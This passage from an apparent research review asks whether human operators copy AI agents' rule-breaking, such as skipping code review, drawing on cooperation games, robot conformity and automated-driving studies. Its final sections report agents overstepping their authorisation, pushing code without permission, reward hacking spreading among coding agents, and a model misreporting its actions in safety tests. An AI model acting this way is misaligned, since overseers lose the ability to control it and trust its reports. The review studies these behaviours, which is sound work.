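Rewards and punishments each increased contributions whether the others seemed to be people or machines, so the gap remained. It disappeared only when participants could use both. Makovi and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. When only rewards were available, participants who had just received two or three from supposed machines tended to give less in the next round, as if testing whether the rewards would continue. Participants who thought the others were human did not. This stopped when punishment was also possible, even though participants punished supposed machines at only about 4% of opportunities.

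The penalty persisted when participants could see what each player gave, so the lack of individual information in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment can't fully explain why they found no penalty. The make-up of the group may matter more. Makovi and colleagues also told some participants that only one or two of the other players were machines, and these participants gave as much as people in groups they believed to be entirely human. This comparison was exploratory and covered only groups that saw total contributions. But in both studies, the penalty was absent when people believed at least one of the other players was human.

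One possible reason is that contributions to a mixed group still benefit people. Two-thirds of what a participant gave away in Mutzner and colleagues' groups went to other humans, whereas in an all-machine group all of it goes to machines. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) found evidence that people care who benefits. Their 1,198 participants cared much more about a machine partner's earnings, and reciprocated more, when they knew a person would receive the money. They cared only weakly when they knew nothing about who would receive it.

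The machine penalty is a poor reason to expect operators to skip code review merely because they work beside an AI agent, since review mainly protects customers, who are people. In a public goods game, the groupmates who set an example also benefit from contributions, so a participant who gives less to machines may be ignoring the machines' example or may not want to enrich them. At work, an operator can take the agent's example seriously without feeling that they owe it anything.

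The penalty could also partly reflect conditional cooperation with machines. In the all-machine condition, each player was a person who believed the others were machines. If all of them gave a little less at first, each would have seen the supposed machines contribute little and might have given less in response. The average gap over 20 rounds would then reflect both a lower a and the effect of an ordinary b.

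This evidence is also dated. Makovi and colleagues collected their data between December 2021 and November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and described the machines as "computer programs that make decisions". Participants had little reason to imagine a machine that could discuss its work with them.

How people interpret a machine's bad behaviour may depend on whether they think it had a motive. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* reports that people don't believe bots want money, but do believe their programming makes them behave as if they did. Someone who takes this view of the AI agent might see an unreviewed push as evidence of what its programmer or manager was willing to allow, and would not see it as laziness or a considered judgement that review is a waste of time.

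### Agents that defect in plain view

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of an AI that people can identify and watch behaving badly, in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. They recruited 1,152 students in China to play the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. In half of the experiment, participants knew from the start whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines". The machines ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 large language model.

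Each participant played ten rounds, each with a new partner. In each round, the two players exchanged messages, made their choices and then saw the result. The researchers gave the agents one of three personas. Selfish agents pursued only their own earnings, cooperative agents tried to help their partners, and fair agents balanced both players' interests while slightly favouring their own. The researchers did not explicitly tell any agent to cooperate or defect. Selfish agents mostly defected, cooperative agents almost always cooperated, and fair agents usually cooperated but sometimes defected after promising to cooperate.

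People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated about one standard deviation less with selfish agents and about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents. All three kinds of agent had the same label and ran on the same model, so the differences in cooperation must come from what the agents said and did. People do respond to a machine's conduct, at least when it affects their own earnings.

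This last condition is important because an agent that skips review takes nothing from the operator. Defecting against a partner who will probably defect is self-protection and doesn't require any belief about how people ought to behave. The experiment also didn't test whether people who had met selfish agents went on to treat other humans worse, which would be closer to an operator letting down customers because of what the agent did.

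Wang and colleagues asked participants to estimate how often others in the same version of the experiment cooperated, and paid a bonus for correct answers. People who had played with selfish agents generally expected others to defect. Those others were also facing selfish agents, so the answers show only how people expected others to treat a selfish machine, not whether an AI's conduct changes descriptive beliefs about humans. Beliefs about others' cooperation were the best predictor of a person's own cooperation with both humans and agents, although people seemed to follow those beliefs less closely with agents. That would fit a lower b for machines, but it is only a correlation.

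The cooperative agents kept their promises almost without exception, yet people cooperated with them less than with other humans. Their partners disagreed about whether other people would return the agents' kindness or exploit it. An AI agent that always waits for review may likewise do little to get people to follow its example. Wang and colleagues suggest that fair agents did better because their willingness to cooperate had limits, as a person's does. Even if this is right, it is no reason to let an agent skip an occasional review to seem more human, because people can exploit a partner who always cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma but cannot exploit an agent by reviewing its code.

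### When colleagues may be using AI

AI can also affect cooperation without being a member of the group. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) used the same public goods game as Fischbacher and colleagues, again with 20 tokens for each player. Their main comparison involved 161 people who were not allowed to use AI. About half read that the ban applied to everyone in their group, while the other half read that some groupmates might be using AI to help make their decisions.

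People whose groupmates might use AI contributed 7.39 tokens on average, 22% less than the 9.53 tokens among the rest. The paper's figure of 29% is the difference as a share of the lower average. The result is only suggestive, because a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference, based on the spread of the contributions, runs from about zero to 4.4 tokens.

Participants also filled in a contribution table like the one Fischbacher and colleagues used. The share of conditional cooperators was 80% when groupmates might use AI and 73% when they couldn't, a difference well within chance. But the tables were less steep when groupmates might use AI. In the equation, b was 0.14 lower and a was 0.75 tokens higher. If the others' average fell from 20 tokens to 0, people whose groupmates might use AI would cut their own contributions by 2.8 tokens less than people whose groupmates couldn't.

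These changes in the tables explain little of the fall in contributions. People expected the others to give about seven or eight tokens, and at that level the higher a and lower b almost cancel out. Their beliefs suggest a different explanation:

| Measure | Groupmates couldn't use AI | Groupmates might use AI |
|---|---|---|
| What people expected others to give | 7.79 tokens | 7.28 tokens |
| What people themselves considered appropriate | 7.26 tokens | 6.47 tokens |
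| What people thought others considered appropriate | 8.64 tokens | 6.61 tokens |
| How close people felt to these groupmates (1 to 11) | 6.2 | 5.0 |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. The mere possibility of AI use barely changed people's descriptive beliefs (what others would do), but it lowered their normative beliefs (what others would approve of).

A second game in the same experiment makes it less likely that people just expected AI users to be shrewder. Each member chose how many hours of effort to put into a joint project, and the lowest effort in the group determined what everyone earned from it. A group does best if everyone chooses the maximum, so Atella-Suri and Kube predicted that people would put in more effort if AI might help the others see this. Instead, average effort fell from 12.6 hours to 10.4. People may have felt more distant from groupmates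 who might use AI, or less sure what they would do. Such uncertainty would have been reasonable, because when the researchers asked for advice on the public goods game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing in 95 of 100 attempts, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving everything in 54 of 100.

For the payments team, this experiment bears on how the operator sees human colleagues rather than the agent. An operator who suspects that colleagues leave most of their decisions to AI may conclude that they wouldn't mind an unreviewed push. The agent could then weaken the review rule even if nobody had ever seen it skip a review. But the participants were strangers who played each game once, while engineers who work together every day can ask each other what they think of review.

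### Rules that come from ChatGPT

None of these games has an explicit rule. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, used a task similar to the traffic light task to study rule-following among 977 Americans. Participants saw 20 coins worth ten cents each, and one disappeared every second until they pressed a stop button. The rule was to press it only after a minus sign had changed to a plus, which happened after 12 seconds. Participants could earn up to $2 by stopping at once, but at most 80 cents if they followed the rule.

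About half of the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the rest read that another participant on the recruitment platform had chosen it. Compliance was 64.3% with ChatGPT's rule and 63.9% with the person's rule. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points.

This finding doesn't show that people treat an AI agent as a peer. A rule-setter tells people what to do, while a peer faces the same rule they do and shows, by following or breaking it, how people actually behave. ChatGPT never had to decide whether to wait for the plus sign, so participants had no example from it to copy. On the payments team, ChatGPT's counterpart would be an AI system that drafted the review policy, not an agent that ignores it.

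The result is also less informative about AI than it seems. Suri and colleagues cite their earlier research, in which compliance was about the same whether the rule came from the experimenter, a political ally, a political opponent or a stranger. If people hardly care who set a rule like this one, an AI rule-setter would make little difference.

The experiment does show that other people's behaviour matters about as much under an AI's rule as under a person's. Participants said what they would do at each possible level of compliance by others. For ChatGPT's rule, 44% said they would follow it if almost nobody else did, and 66% if almost everyone did. For the person's rule, the figures were 47% and 70%. In both cases, 31% said they would follow the rule only if enough others did. Premise 1 therefore seems to hold for rules that an AI sets, which may matter as companies begin to let AI systems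 write procedures. But the "others" in these questions were human, so the answers aren't evidence for or against premise 3.

Suri and colleagues also asked participants how close they felt to ChatGPT and to other people on the platform, using the same 11-point scale as Atella-Suri and Kube. Closeness averaged 3.9 for ChatGPT and 5.7 for other people. Closeness to the rule-setter was not significantly linked to whether participants followed the rule in the task, but it was linked to whether they said they would follow it. In those answers, compliance was about two percentage points higher for each additional point of closeness, whether the rule-setter was ChatGPT or a person.

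Suri and colleagues interpret this as showing that people who feel closer to the rule-setter adjust their behaviour more to what others do, but their figures suggest something slightly different. The table below compares people who felt relatively close to the rule-setter with those who felt relatively distant.

| Rule-setter and closeness | Would comply if almost nobody else did | Would comply if almost everyone else did | Difference |
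|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, close | 52% | 71% | 19 points |
| ChatGPT, distant | 36% | 61% | 25 points |
| Person, close | 53% | 74% | 20 points |
| Person, distant | 41% | 65% | 24 points |

People who felt close to the rule-setter had a higher a, meaning they were more willing to comply whatever others did. Other people's behaviour seemed to affect them slightly less. Closeness may not have caused these differences, because people who felt close were also more likely to think that one should generally follow rules in such situations, and the researchers measured closeness only after the task.

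If closeness does matter, it could help explain why some people might comply slightly less with an AI's rules. ChatGPT scored 1.8 points lower on the closeness scale, and at two percentage points of compliance per scale point, that implies a drop of nearly four percentage points. The conditional answers were one to four percentage points lower for ChatGPT's rule at every level of others' compliance, though chance could explain these differences. The effect is small and concerns obedience to an AI, so it doesn't show that operators who feel close to an AI coworker are more likely to copy its lapses.

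### An AI violator that people can identify

An operator who sees the agent push a change without review knows that the agent did it and that it broke a rule. The experiments reproduce only parts of this situation:

| Experiment | What people knew or believed | Could they see an individual machine behave badly? | Was there a rule to break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutzner and colleagues | One of three groupmates was an AI | No, only the group's total | No |
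| Makovi and colleagues | All three groupmates were machines | Yes, in most conditions, but the "machines" were people | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Each partner was an AI | Yes | No, but agents could break promises |
| Atella-Suri and Kube | Groupmates might use AI | No | No |
| Suri and colleagues | An AI had set the rule | No | Yes |

If the operator can identify the violator, its example could be more or less harmful than in Mutzner and colleagues' game. The operator has something specific to copy, but can also discount it as the agent's behaviour. In the earlier example, only 40% of the week's changes went through review because of the agent's pushes. An operator who sees only that figure might conclude that the team has stopped caring about review. If the log shows who pushed each change, the operator can see that every human colleague still waits for review. Clearly labelling the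 agent's pushes might therefore keep the operator following the review rule, provided the operator thinks the rule is mainly for people.

Several findings suggest that operators would give an identifiable agent's lapses less weight than a person's. Participants in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment saw the AI more as a tool than as a teammate, and those in Wang and colleagues' experiment seemed to follow descriptive norms less closely with agents than with humans. But people's strong reaction to selfish agents makes a weight of zero unlikely. People also match what computers give in public goods games, although much of that matching may come from confusion. In the Y task, a rule-breaker from another group did about as much damage as one from the participant's own group, so social distance alone may not protect people from a bad example.

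In the traffic light task, compliance was 11.5 percentage points lower when one human rule-breaker joined four careful peers. A smaller drop seems more likely when the rule-breaker is an AI agent that the operator counts as one teammate among five. The mixed-group experiments are less reassuring about operators who work mostly with AI agents.

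## When people copy risky behaviour from machines

None of the cooperation games let participants watch a machine break a rule that also applied to them. In 2024, two researchers in South Korea came closer, with robots that crossed the road on a red light. They showed 30 adults seven short videos in random order and asked them to imagine being a man waiting at a narrow pedestrian crossing. In six videos, the man waited with three companions, who were people, personal-assistant robots or plainer delivery robots. The companions either crossed on red or stayed put, and participants said whether they would cross.

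| Companions | Would cross after companions crossed | Would cross after companions waited | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 3% | 77 points |
| Assistant robots | 60% | 13% | 47 points |
| Delivery robots | 53% | 27% | 27 points |

The researchers concluded that people conform to robots much as they do to humans. But their test compared only the total number of times participants chose to cross, which was 25 out of 60 with human companions and 22 and 24 with the two kinds of robot. Those totals combine responses to good and bad examples, so they don't show how closely participants followed either. The last column of the table measures this, and corresponds to b in the equation for cooperation games. By this measure, the assistant robots had about 60% as much influence as people, and the delivery robots about 35%. A rough calculation that treats every answer as independent suggests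 that the delivery robots' weaker influence is unlikely to be due to chance, though the result for the assistant robots is less certain.

This is the closest we have to a measurement of how much people are influenced by a machine they can see breaking a rule. If the same discount applied to the 11.5-point drop in the traffic light task, an AI agent that skips review would lower compliance in a careful team by about four to seven points. The estimate is fragile, though. Participants only imagined crossing, and anyone who watched all seven videos could guess what the experiment was about. Three companions who act together also set a stronger example than one agent among four careful colleagues. And some participants may have followed companions who crossed on red because they took it as a sign that no car was coming.

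Participants followed companions who waited more often than companions who crossed, which the researchers took as a sign that robots could encourage good behaviour. But most people may intend to wait at a red light anyway. The seventh video was a control that could have shown whether they do, but the reported results omit it.

Participants also rated the robots that crossed as less moral than the robots that waited, and more likely to be malfunctioning. More than half still said they would cross with them. An operator might likewise see an agent's unreviewed push as a fault and still be influenced by it.

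Other experiments cover only part of the question. Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and Scassellati, in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, had 80 people play rock-paper-scissors with a robot that cheated against some of them and cursed at or insulted others. The researchers measured how people saw the robot and engaged with it, not whether they began to cheat too. In *If you Cheat, I Cheat* (2021), students worked with a robot teammate, but another student did the cheating in front of them. *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?* (2024) studied good behaviour. People in a simulated environment watched humans help robots or robots help humans, and the results suggest that such scenes can establish new norms of helping.

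*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes rule-breaking that spread by imitation, but only among machines. The AI coding agents had instructions not to cheat on the tests that checked their work, and they seldom cheated when working alone. After one instance of cheating passed an automated check, cheating spread through their teams. An operator who works with several agents may therefore see several bad examples instead of one.

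No study has yet directly tested whether operators copy risky behaviour from AI agents. The closest evidence about actual behaviour comes from driving, where people share the road with machines that can safely do things people can't.

### Driving beside machines that follow closely

Time headway is the time a car would take, at its current speed, to cover the gap to the vehicle in front. At 100 km/h, a headway of one second is a gap of about 28 metres, and 0.3 seconds is about 8 metres.

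Suppose that the vehicle in front brakes hard, and the driver behind brakes equally hard after a reaction time of r seconds. The second vehicle travels for r seconds at full speed before it starts to slow down, so it stops in time only if:

headway ≥ r

*Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behaviour of Human Drivers*, by Zhang, Masoud and Masoud, cites human reaction times from 0.3 to 2.4 seconds. Automated vehicles can react faster, so engineers expect them to travel in platoons, or closely spaced convoys, with headways of about 0.3 seconds. A person who follows that closely takes a risk that the automated vehicles don't, because the person may react too late. Similarly, an agent that runs two thousand tests on each change may need less review than an operator who runs none.

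In *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons*, Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues (2014) tested whether drivers copy the short headways of nearby platoons. Thirty people in a driving simulator followed a car along a motorway. The platoons kept headways of 0.3 seconds in one condition and 1.4 seconds in another, and a third condition had no platoons. Drivers followed the car in front more closely when the platoons kept the short headway than when they kept the long one. They also spent more time with a headway below one second, which the researchers treated as a safety threshold.

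This design is useful because both of the conditions that Gouy and colleagues compared included automated platoons. The platoons drove differently in each, so the result concerns b, the response to a machine's conduct, rather than a general reaction to machines. The platoons were also in the surrounding traffic, not directly ahead, so drivers had no reason to think that the car they were following had become safer to follow. But the experiment had no condition in which human drivers kept equally short gaps, so it can't show whether people copy machines less than they copy other people. Also, nobody stated a rule about headway, whereas a manager does state one about review.

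Gouy and colleagues found that the effect didn't carry over from one platoon condition to the other. In the traffic light task, however, people were still more likely to break the rule after the rule-breakers had gone. The drivers may have been adjusting to the gaps they could see at the time, without changing their minds about what a proper gap is.

In *Effects of assignments of dedicated automated vehicle lanes and inter-vehicle distances* (2022), a later experiment, 36 people drove beside a lane reserved for platoons of automated vehicles, which kept gaps of 4, 10 or 18 metres. People followed the car in front less safely beside platoons with 4-metre gaps than beside those with wider gaps. They also drove less safely, and under more mental strain, when the platoons travelled at 110 km/h. Strain could therefore explain some of the unsafe driving in such experiments, since people who feel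 overloaded may drive worse without copying anyone.

Drivers seem to copy the risky behaviour of automated vehicles only when they can see it clearly. In *The impact of a dedicated lane for connected and automated vehicles*, Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues (2021) gave 51 people three simulated drives on a three-lane motorway. The first had only human-driven traffic. In the other two, 43% of vehicles were automated and travelled in platoons of two or three with headways of 0.3 seconds. When the platoons were spread across all lanes and looked like other traffic, people drove as they had in the first drive. When the platoons had their own marked lane, people followed other cars more closely and accepted gaps up to 12.7% shorter when merging.

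The same share of vehicles kept short gaps in both drives, so a driver who somehow noticed how every vehicle behaved should have reacted the same way to both. But the drives differed in several other ways. The marked lane concentrated the platoons, and the researchers told participants beforehand that automated vehicles would be using it.

Razmi Rad and colleagues also describe an experiment by Schoenmakers, Yang and Farah (2021) that better indicates that visibility matters. Drivers followed the vehicle ahead more closely beside a lane of automated platoons when only road markings separated them from it. When a barrier partly blocked their view of the platoons, the gaps they left differed only marginally from those in a drive without platoons. The barrier may also have made drivers more cautious for other reasons, such as having less room to swerve.

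The effects vary greatly in size. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026), in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, give figures from several earlier studies. In the experiment by Razmi Rad and colleagues, headways were 0.058 seconds shorter in the lane next to the platoons than in the lane farthest from them, or only 1.6 metres at 100 km/h. Faster traffic in the nearer lane could account for some of this difference. At the other extreme, de Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij (2023) found that median headway fell from 2.09 seconds when all other traffic was human-driven to 1.70 seconds when half of it was automated and 1.35 seconds when all of it was.

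In De Zwart and colleagues' study, the automated cars looked the same as the human-driven ones but kept shorter headways. Participants may therefore have copied them without thinking of them as machines, just as an operator might copy an unreviewed push from a log that doesn't show who made it. Smoother traffic is another possible explanation, because it is easier to stay close to a car whose speed barely changes.

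Machines that drive cautiously might also make people more cautious. Reddy and colleagues describe a 2022 simulator experiment by Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi in which the automated cars generally kept longer gaps than other traffic. When participants drove among these cars, their average headway on the main highway rose from 3 seconds to 3.5. But near the on-ramps it fell from 2.3 seconds to 1.3, possibly because of congestion.

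### Copying or comfort?

A driver may also get closer to an automated car because it seems predictable, not because they are copying it. They may well do the same if the car always leaves a long gap. Experiments can separate these explanations by changing how a car looks without changing how it drives.

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, ran an experiment on a real road in the Netherlands with 18 people driving their own cars. The same professional driver always drove the other car. For half of the comparison, that car had a fake laser sensor on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver kept his hands low on the wheel, where participants couldn't easily see them.

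Participants signalled the last moment they would pull out in front of an approaching car. They accepted smaller gaps when the car appeared to drive itself, and left less space after overtaking it. The car drove similarly in both cases, so copying can't explain the difference. Soni and colleagues suggest that drivers may exploit automated cars, and participants did interact more closely with the car after reading positive descriptions of its behaviour.

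Reddy and colleagues had 47 participants each make four simulated drives, independently varying whether the other vehicles looked automated or ordinary and whether they drove in an automated or a human style. When the car ahead looked automated, participants left about 1.5 metres less space behind it when traffic stopped. Driving style had no clear effect on this gap, and differences in headway while moving were not robust. The evidence for the smaller gap is also fairly weak, because the researchers tested several aspects of driving and this result only just reached statistical significance.

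This experiment provides little evidence about whether people copy a machine that takes risks, because its automated driving style was the careful one. That style kept steady headways and strictly obeyed the speed limit, whereas the human style slightly exceeded it. The experiment provides more evidence about good examples, since vehicles that strictly obeyed the limit did not clearly make participants want to drive more slowly. Even this does not show that people ignore how machines drive. Participants saw the driving style mostly earlier in the route, and on the stretch where the researchers measured their driving, the car ahead followed the same speed patterns whatever its style.

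Data from real roads could reflect either copying or comfort. Reddy and colleagues cite an analysis of recordings from Waymo, a company that runs self-driving cars, in which people followed automated cars at 2.23 seconds on average and human-driven ones at 2.38. Zhang and colleagues also found shorter and less variable headways behind automated cars, using recordings from a test fleet run by the ride-hailing company Lyft. But a driver directly behind an automated car can't easily see how closely it follows the car ahead, so comfort seems more likely than copying. Zhang and colleagues also inferred when a driver had noticed that the car was automated from unexplained changes in the driver's headway. This could have biased the comparison, because they selected data partly by the behaviour they wanted to measure.

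A person's own machine can influence them too. Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2020), in *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, analysed data from 28 people in a driving simulator. The simulated car drove itself, staying either 0.5 or 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead, and then handed back control. Afterwards, people left shorter gaps than they had at the start, and the gaps shrank more after the 0.5-second periods. They seemed unaware of the change, and said they preferred the longer gap when the car was driving.

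Some of the overall reduction may come from getting used to the simulator, because the comparison drive always came first. Practice is a weaker explanation for the larger effect of the 0.5-second gap, because the researchers balanced the order of the two gaps. But people may have been continuing what the car had just been doing, without copying a norm. The reduction was larger when they took over with a car already in front of them. People who played a game on a touch screen during the automated periods changed about as much as people who watched the road, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

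Of the driving studies, this one most resembles the work of an operator whose agent acts with the operator's own permissions. That operator takes over a process already running at the agent's pace, and may simply keep to it. Participants said they preferred longer gaps, which suggests that people can keep to a machine's pace even when they disapprove of what it does. However, Louw and colleagues note mixed results from research on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Some drivers left shorter gaps after using it, experienced users in another study left longer ones, and a third study found no change.

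### Urging and example

Robots can get people to take more risks by encouraging them. In *The robot made me do it* (2020), participants played a game in which they pumped up a balloon on a screen, earning more with each pump but losing the money if it burst. Those whose robot urged them on took more risks, but a robot's mere presence had no such effect. Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues (2025), in *Robots to the rescue*, later found that a robot's discouragement reduced young adults' risk-taking.

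Bad written advice can have similar effects. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) found that advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether an AI system or a person had written it. Advice promoting honesty did not make them more honest.

None of these machines demonstrated the risky behaviour, so the results can't show how much an agent influences people when it silently pushes its own changes.

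Conformity experiments are closer to this question, because the machines in them give their own answers first. Most follow the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s had groups of actors give the same wrong answer to an easy question about the length of lines and found that many people went along with them. Vollmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the actors with three small humanoid robots. Discover's *Children Give in to Robot Peer Pressure* reports that 43 children aged seven to nine took part, and Bower reports in Science News that children tended to repeat the robots' wrong answers while adults resisted.

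Other results for adults are mixed. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites one experiment in which robots that only stated their opinions had no significant influence, and another in which people conformed to a group of robots. It also cites a study in which people changed their opinions more when they watched a robot persuade another agent than when the robot tried to persuade them directly. Urging people may therefore not always influence them more than what they observe.

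People seem more likely to copy a machine's answer when a second machine agrees with it. In *The black sheep effect*, Steain, Stanton and Stevens (2019) had 18 students track a hidden object under moving cups, with a robot on either side giving answers. When both robots gave the same answer and the student had given a different one, students switched to the robots' answer 54% of the time. They switched only 22% of the time when just one robot disagreed with them, and never when all three answers differed.

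Steain and colleagues told the students that the robots used different algorithms from different universities, so agreement between them looked like independent confirmation. Two copies of the same AI agent that both skip review don't independently confirm each other, though an operator might still treat them as two separate sources. The students also wanted the right answer to a factual question. A robot that is good at tracking cups can help with that, but it can't show them whether a rule is worth obeying.

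In a second experiment, with 72 students, Steain and colleagues studied reactions to a "deviant" robot, meaning one that was unfriendly or often wrong, not one that broke rules. Students believed that psychologists at their own university had written one robot's software and engineers elsewhere had written the other's. When their own university's robot often gave wrong answers, they rated it as less trustworthy and less intelligent than an equally inaccurate robot from elsewhere, and sat farther from it. Yet they didn't adopt its answers significantly less often than those of a good robot from their university. People may think poorly of a machine and still follow it, as they seemed to do with the robots that crossed on red.

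Machines may also seem less confident than people. *Hard to Resist Quicker Decisions* (2026) reports that people in mixed groups of humans and robots conformed more when the others answered quickly, and that quick answers had more influence when they came from humans, because the humans seemed more confident. A colleague who pushes a fix without hesitating may therefore seem more certain that review is unnecessary than an agent that pushes one in two seconds, which may just seem fast.

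### Is AI a weak role model?

In 2021, three researchers reviewed the evidence on whether AI could corrupt people's ethics. They distinguished four roles an AI system can play: a role model behaves badly where people can see it, an advisor recommends bad behaviour, a partner takes part in it, and a delegate carries it out for someone else. They judged that AI role models were less of a concern than human ones, and that AI advisors were about as corrupting as human advisors. They worried more about AI partners and delegates, which let people profit from wrongdoing while feeling less guilty.

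This view was reasonable at the time, but the evidence on role models was thin. The reviewers described the findings on whether adults conform to machines as mixed but negative on balance, and noted that none concerned moral behaviour. Some of the findings also came from studies in which robots gave wrong answers to simple visual questions, such as which line is longer. Adults have little reason to believe a robot when they can see the right answer themselves, but an operator can't as easily check how strictly the team applies a rule.

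Later evidence supports their ranking but makes machines look less harmless as role models. In the road-crossing experiment, robots had less influence than people, but their influence was still considerable. The simulator studies from 2021 and 2022 strengthen the case that people adjust to risky driving by machines, although they measured headway, which is a matter of degree, and gave drivers no rule to break. Later evidence supports the concern about delegates even more strongly. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* reports that machines overwhelmingly complied when people asked them to cheat fully, while human agents were much more likely to refuse.

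The reviewers also warned that a weak influence can do a lot of harm at a large scale. Suppose one unreviewed push by an agent affects an operator a third as much as one by a colleague. If the effects add up, an agent that skips review 60 times a week would have far more total influence than a colleague who skips it once a month. But people may form one impression of the agent and stop reacting to further examples. In the traffic light task, the share of peers who broke the rule mattered more than their number. Each peer acted only once, so the results don't show what the sixtieth lapse by the same machine would add.

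## What operators see of an AI agent's compliance with review, access and shutdown procedures

Premise 4 is that operators see whether the agent complies. This premise is necessary because an unnoticed lapse cannot set a descriptive norm. Even operators who see an unreviewed change may not consider it a lapse if they think the agent is exempt from the review rule.

### How often agents overstep

Agents sometimes exceed their authorisation. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 security incidents involving AI agents, of which 72 caused harm in actual use. Most of the others were attacks that researchers demonstrated or failures that developers found in their own tests. In 27 of the 199, the agent went beyond the scope of its task. In another 27, it took a high-impact action for which a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or narrower permissions.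 *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which draws on public reports, includes a case much like the payments team's. A coding agent pushed code straight to a production repository, despite instructions not to do so without the user's permission.

Such collections can't show how often agents overstep, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the rate by running four coding products about 7,500 times on harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder. With the three more permissive products, the agent did something outside the task, such as deleting the only backup of some login credentials, in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the underlying model. With the fourth, which asks before continuing, the rate was 0.2% to 4.5%.

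These rates probably overstate what operators see in ordinary work, since Qu and colleagues kept only tasks that a careless agent would get wrong. In many of the lapses, the agent misjudged a limit that nobody had stated. In paired tests of one product, the agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the instructions omitted the limits and in none when they stated them. An operator who saw an agent delete the wrong file might think it clumsy without concluding that rules don't matter. The payments team's review rule is explicit, so an unreviewed push there would look more like defiance.

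AI developers report similar problems. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). In testing, the model had carried on with tasks without asking permission and had sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI also acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models went beyond their intended boundaries during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

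The misreporting matters for premise 4 because an operator who relies on the agent's own account of its work may never learn that it skipped a step. Some lapses go unnoticed even at the companies that build the agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's automated monitor caught every incident its employees had reported, as well as others they hadn't.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. The example an agent sets for operators may therefore change with each update, even though its name and role on the team stay the same.

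### Three procedures compared

Code review, access approval and shutdown differ in how much an agent's conduct can teach an operator. Details vary between workplaces, but a typical software team might look like this:

| | Code review | Access approval | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must follow the procedure | The author of a change and its reviewer | The person who needs access and the one who grants it | Whoever is on watch when the alarm sounds |
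| Is the agent under the same rule? | Often, at least on paper | Often unclear, because it may use its operator's permissions | Rarely, since its duty is to stop when told |
| What the operator sees | Merged changes, comments and approvals | Requests for permission, unless somebody has turned them off | Alarms and halted jobs |
| How often the occasion arises | Several times a day | Up to hundreds of times a day | Rarely |
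| Who bears the cost of a lapse | Customers, and the engineers who repair the damage | The owners of the data or systems | Anyone the runaway process harms |

An agent's example should influence operators most in code review, because operators and agents both submit changes, can be subject to the same rule, and leave the same kind of record.

### Code review: what the record shows

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, a pull request is a proposed change that someone must accept before it becomes part of a project. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only by other AI agents, and 16% had reviews in which a person visibly took part.

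In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found visible human participation in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. An operator on one of these projects might well conclude that nobody bothers with review any more, but would have little reason to think that agents were setting a lower standard than their human colleagues.

The record also understates compliance. If a reviewer reads a change and approves it without comment, these data don't show the review, so Duma and colleagues had to count the change as unreviewed. An operator who skims the comments would make the same mistake, and could underestimate how often both agents and people comply.

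Sometimes it is also a person who breaks the rule. An agent that submits a pull request and waits has followed the procedure. If a person then accepts the change without reading it, that person has skipped the review, and colleagues who notice are seeing a human ignore the procedure. The payments team's agent, however, could skip the review itself because it can push changes live without a person.

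About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix an error, compared with 2% of their comments on other people's pull requests. Among changes with any recorded review, 8% of the agents' changes and 25% of the people's were reviewed only by people. An operator may therefore see colleagues directing agents more often than reading code.

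*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect greater care or worse code, but they don't suggest that reviewers carelessly approve AI-written changes.

According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), open-source projects with AI policies generally allow the use of AI but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. Under such a policy, the operator is officially at fault if an agent pushes code without review.

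### Access: the operator as gatekeeper

The operator is often the person who grants an agent access. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user for approval before running commands or changing files. An agent that asks for too much access has still followed the procedure, so if the operator clicks "approve" without reading the request, the operator is the one who has failed to follow it.
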